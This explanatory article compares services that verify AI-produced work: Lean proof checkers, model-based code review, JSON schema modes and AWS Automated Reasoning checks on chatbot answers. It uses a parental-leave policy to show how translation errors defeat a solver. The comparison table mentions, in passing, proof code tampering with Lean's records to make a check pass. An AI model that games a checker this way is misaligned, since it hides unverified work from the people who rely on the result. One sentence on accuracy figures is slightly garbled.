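An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the programming-languages researcher Alcides Fonseca describes how Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Harmonic reports a speed gain of 31 to 38 per cent. Unlike the tests used for Bun's port, such a proof covers every input, but any mistake left in the original will also be in the new version.

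Specialists have warned against expecting too much of these products. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Antithesis sells software testing, so Wilson has a commercial interest in the comparison. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

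Some products use a language model to review each code change, but the model's review doesn't guarantee that the change is correct. A team can reasonably let a failed test block a change automatically. The model's comments are better used to show a human reviewer where to look, and its approval shouldn't replace the tests or the reviewer.

### Checking structured data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer modes that constrain a model's output to a schema, which the developer writes and sends with the request. Output that matches the schema has the required structure, but its values may still be wrong.

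A service may not enforce every rule in JSON Schema, the standard language for describing the structure of JSON data. Ferguson and colleagues cite JSONSchemaBench, a test of constrained-decoding systems that found large differences in how much of the language they supported and how reliably. A service may refuse a schema with an unsupported rule, which is inconvenient but safe, or it may accept the schema and ignore the rule.

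The bookkeeper can test whether a service enforces the ledger's schema by asking the model to return account 731 and the date 31 February. If either comes back unchanged, the service isn't enforcing the rule against it. If both come back corrected, the test proves little, because the model may have corrected them without being forced to.

The safest course is to run a separate validator on every output. Free validators, such as the Python library `jsonschema`, exist for most programming languages. They don't depend on the model or its vendor, so they also work on output from a model with no schema mode.

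Checking the values requires correct answers to compare them with. The scoring program from Ferguson and colleagues is free, but preparing the correct answers took people about eight hours for each company report with 369 fields and about 20 minutes for each credit agreement with 13. The program is therefore better suited to evaluating a service on a small sample than to checking every document. Its exact and numerical comparisons don't use a language model, but some of its looser ones do.

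### Checking answers against a written policy

Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), test whether a chatbot's answers agree with a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that language models translate the text into logic, which a program can test.

Suppose the policy says that staff may take parental leave only if they work full time and have been employed for at least 12 months, and that everyone who meets both conditions may take it. The process then has three steps:

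1. *The policy becomes rules.* The service creates variables for whether the person works full time, the number of months employed and whether they may take leave. The rule is that leave is allowed exactly when the person works full time and the number of months is at least 12.
2. *The question and answer become statements about the same variables.* An employee writes, "I work full time and started eight months ago. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. In logic, full time is true, months is 8 and leave is allowed.
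3. *A solver tests the answer.* It looks for values that satisfy the rule, the employee's facts and the answer all at once. There are none, so the answer contradicts the policy.

If the chatbot had said no, the solver would have looked for a case in which the rule and the facts hold but that answer is false. It would have found none, so "no" follows from the policy. If the employee hadn't given a start date, both yes and no would be possible, and the chatbot should ask for the date.

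The solver does the last step exactly, but a mistake in either translation can make its result useless. Suppose the service translated the policy into a one-way rule that anyone who works full time and has been employed for 12 months may take leave. That rule does not cover an employee with eight months' service, so the wrong answer no longer contradicts it. An employer who blocked only answers flagged as contradictions would let this one through.

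An answer can also include claims that the rules don't cover. For example, the chatbot might add that the leave is on full pay, but the rules above have no variable for pay. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes a result called `NO_TRANSLATIONS`, which can appear alongside other results when the service can't translate part of the text. That part is unchecked, even if the rest passes. Another result, `TOO_COMPLEX`, can appear when a very long answer makes hundreds of connected claims.

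AWS offers two kinds of test for the translations. It generates scenarios from the rules, and the user judges whether each should be possible. For example, a scenario in which someone takes leave after eight months would expose the one-way rule. The user can also write questions and answers with known verdicts to test the second translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes an update that links each rule to the original text, so people who know the policy but not formal logic can review the rules more easily.

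AWS advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy for the checks. That figure is the best result, not the typical one, and accuracy can be high even when f is high if most of the test answers were right.

The figure also depends on whether a correct verdict means one that fits the translated rules or one that fits the policy itself. It is Amazon's own claim about its product. Even an independent test on someone else's policy would give little evidence of how accurate the service would be on a new one. An employer should therefore try the service on its own policy, using the kind of wrong answers its chatbot actually gives.

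For a policy this short, it's simpler to have the chatbot collect the two facts and let two lines of ordinary code decide whether the employee may take leave. Amazon's checks make more sense when there are many rules and users' questions are too unpredictable for a fixed form.

Luminance, which sells contract-analysis software, released a beta version of a similar product in November 2026. It translates the clauses of a contract into rules and uses a theorem prover to look for conflicts and unexpected consequences. Luminance tried it on the 400-page document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The analysis took about ten minutes and cost around $20 in model usage. It showed that a trust elects four of the seven directors but can't choose one of those four on its own. The example comes from a press release, and a lawyer would still have to compare the translated rules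 with the clauses.

### Comparing the guarantees

The services differ most in who writes the specification and in whether the user can confirm a pass without the provider:

| Service | Who writes the specification | What a pass means | How to confirm it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | User | Valid proof of the user's statement | Run it again on another machine | Free (November 2026) |
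| AXLE `verify_proof` | User | The same, unless the code tampered with Lean's records | Run comparator | Free, with limits (November 2026) |
| Aristotle, for Lean projects | User, or a model working from English | Valid proof of the theorem as written | Run comparator and review any theorem that a model wrote | Account needed (October 2026) |
| Aleph Prover | User | Valid proof of the user's theorem | Run comparator | Account needed (May 2026) |
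| CI tests | Developers | The tests passed on one machine | Run the tests elsewhere | Depends on the provider |
| Model-based code review | Nobody, beyond the request itself | The model found nothing it considered serious | Not possible for an approval | Depends on the provider |
| Schema modes | User | The output follows the rules that the service enforces | Run a separate validator | Through each vendor's API |
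| Automated Reasoning checks | Models, with review by the user | The translated answer agrees with the translated policy | Review both translations | AWS account (February 2026) |

Users of any of these services should keep the specification, the output and the version of the checker with each result. If someone later finds a bug in the checker or a mistake in a policy's rules, users can tell which results to check again. Since June 2026, AXLE's responses have included the exact version of the software that handled each request, and AWS lets users save a fixed version of a policy before putting it into use.
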